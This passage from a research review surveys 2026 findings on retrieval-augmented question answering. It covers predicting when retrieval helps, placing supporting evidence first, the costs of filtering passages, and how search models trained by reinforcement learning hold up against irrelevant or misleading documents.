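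Selection usually helped less with the stronger retriever, E5, and in a few cases slightly lowered the score. This is the same trade-off as with the check on answers. Mistaken decisions to ignore the passages lower the score more when the passages help more often.

Whether retrieval appears to help can also depend on how answer quality is measured. BM25 passages lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 43.9 to 32.9 on an entailment measure, but raised it from 30.6 to 34.5 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A predictor trained on one measure might therefore turn retrieval off where a predictor trained on the other would turn it on. Dado and colleagues also trained their predictors on 24,000 questions with known answers from each collection, and many organisations would not have that much data.

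Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, made a different prediction in November: whether an entire combination of reader, retriever and task is worth using. Their method resembles multiplying the number of passages of each kind by the effect of each kind. In the simpler version, they measure how a reader's score changes with only supporting passages and with only misleading ones, then count how often each retriever returns them:

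forecast gain = (share supporting × gain from supporting) + (share misleading × gain from misleading)

Testing another retriever then requires only counting its passages, without generating new answers from the reader. On HotpotQA, forecasting the gains from 14 retrieval set-ups took 96 generated answers, while testing them all directly on the same 32 questions took 480. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.75 F1 points and led to the correct decision about whether to use retrieval in all 14 set-ups. A more detailed version, which distinguishes the passage containing the answer from those that lead to it, was right in 23 of 24 set-ups across three collections.

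Deciding whether to use retrieval was often easy because it improved scores by a wide margin, including a gain of 31 points in one HotpotQA set-up. On the first 16 of the 24 set-ups, the simpler version also made the right decision every time, although its forecasts were off by 8.3 points on average. More importantly, EviCast turns retrieval on or off for all questions at once. It could therefore be right to recommend retrieval for a set-up with a large average gain, even if retrieval corrupted many answers.

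### Putting the evidence first

Another option is to keep all the passages but change their order. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) describes a HotpotQA question about the lead character in the sitcom *Get Smart*. With the passages in their original order, the model answered "Agent 99", another character. With the supporting passages moved to the front and the distracting ones still included, it answered "Maxwell Smart".

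In the July 2026 experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a 14-billion-parameter model for each arrangement, on 4,000 questions. These are the F1 scores on 300 others from each collection:

| Passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original order | 78.0 | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| All, supporting ones first | 80.6 | 82.2 | 65.1 |
| Supporting text only | 79.6 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
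| Top five from a ranking model | 76.8 | 66.3 | 45.9 |

Moving the evidence to the front raised scores by 2.6 to 7.0 points. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several simpler ones, removing the other passages added a further 9.6 points, so order was only part of the problem. Some of the gain from reordering may be due to truncation, since 14% of the MuSiQue prompts in the original order were too long and lost text at the end. The gain remained, however, when Liao and colleagues considered only prompts that still included the supporting text.

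Position does not fully explain the results. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model, F1 was 53.9 with the evidence first, 44.3 with it last, 40.1 with it in the middle, and 37.9 with it left in the original order.

The top-five row shows the cost of filtering more clearly than most other experiments do. In a larger test with 1,000 questions from each collection, Liao and colleagues separated the questions for which the top five included all the supporting passages from those for which it did not:

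| Collection | Questions with all support kept | Change in F1 when all support was kept | Change in F1 when some was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.8% | +0.2 | −40.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7% | +1.4 | −28.0 |
| MuSiQue | 31.3% | +6.5 | −22.2 |

Removing unnecessary passages raised scores by at most 6.5 points, while removing a necessary one lowered them by at least 22. At these rates, a filter would have to keep all the evidence for about 77% of MuSiQue questions for the gains to offset the losses.

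The perfect ordering is not available in practice, because it relies on labels showing which passages support the answer. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a ranking model on such labels and used its top five passages. This scored 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about the same as reading every passage (79.3), and 59.6 on MuSiQue, compared with 56.8 for reading every passage. Perfect ordering scored higher on both, at 83.5 and 64.2. The passage order also has to match the order used in training, since a reader trained with the evidence first did much worse when the passages were in their original order.

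### Models that learn to search by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many sequences of searches and answers and is trained to favor those that end well, usually in a correct answer. Results from 2026 suggest that this does not reliably teach the model to ignore useless search results, even though following them seldom earns a reward.

*TRIO* (2026) has the clearest test with irrelevant text. The test replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages that the retriever had ranked 998th to 1,000th. Search-R1, a widely studied model trained in this way, was more sensitive to the change than other methods. However, the developers of a competing system made the comparison, and one of its two question sets, Bamboogle, has only about 120 questions. Small differences on Bamboogle mean little, since another method's score there rose from 15.2% to 19.2% when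 three passages were replaced instead of one.

*DeepStress* (2026) degraded the documents in several ways. Search-R1 still answered 78% to 80% of the questions correctly when the documents merely came from sources that looked untrustworthy. Another kind of degradation raised its share of wrong answers from 19.5% to 79.2%, so it mostly gave false answers when it could have abstained. The systems tested rejected irrelevant documents more easily than relevant but false ones, which agrees with the experiments on prompted models.

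Two other papers report more encouraging results. In *KARL* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's answers whether its searches had found all, some or none of the necessary documents. When documents were missing, the model may have improved because poor search results misled it less, because it reasoned better or because it made better use of what it already knew. *HyperEyes* (2026) tested resistance to misleading text more directly by adding up to ten misleading snippets to the last search in a sequence that had led to a right answer. The snippets did little harm to the trained agent's answers, but its developers credit the worked examples they used for supervised training, not the reinforcement learning.

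More reasoning does not reliably prevent the harm either. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that all three kinds of distracting material it tested significantly lowered accuracy. Two models with search and a high level of reasoning failed more often after retrieval than before or during it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching generally improved answers to answerable questions but made models less likely to abstain when a question had no answer. Unnecessary searching was more common in complex reasoning models, and noisy search results made it worse.
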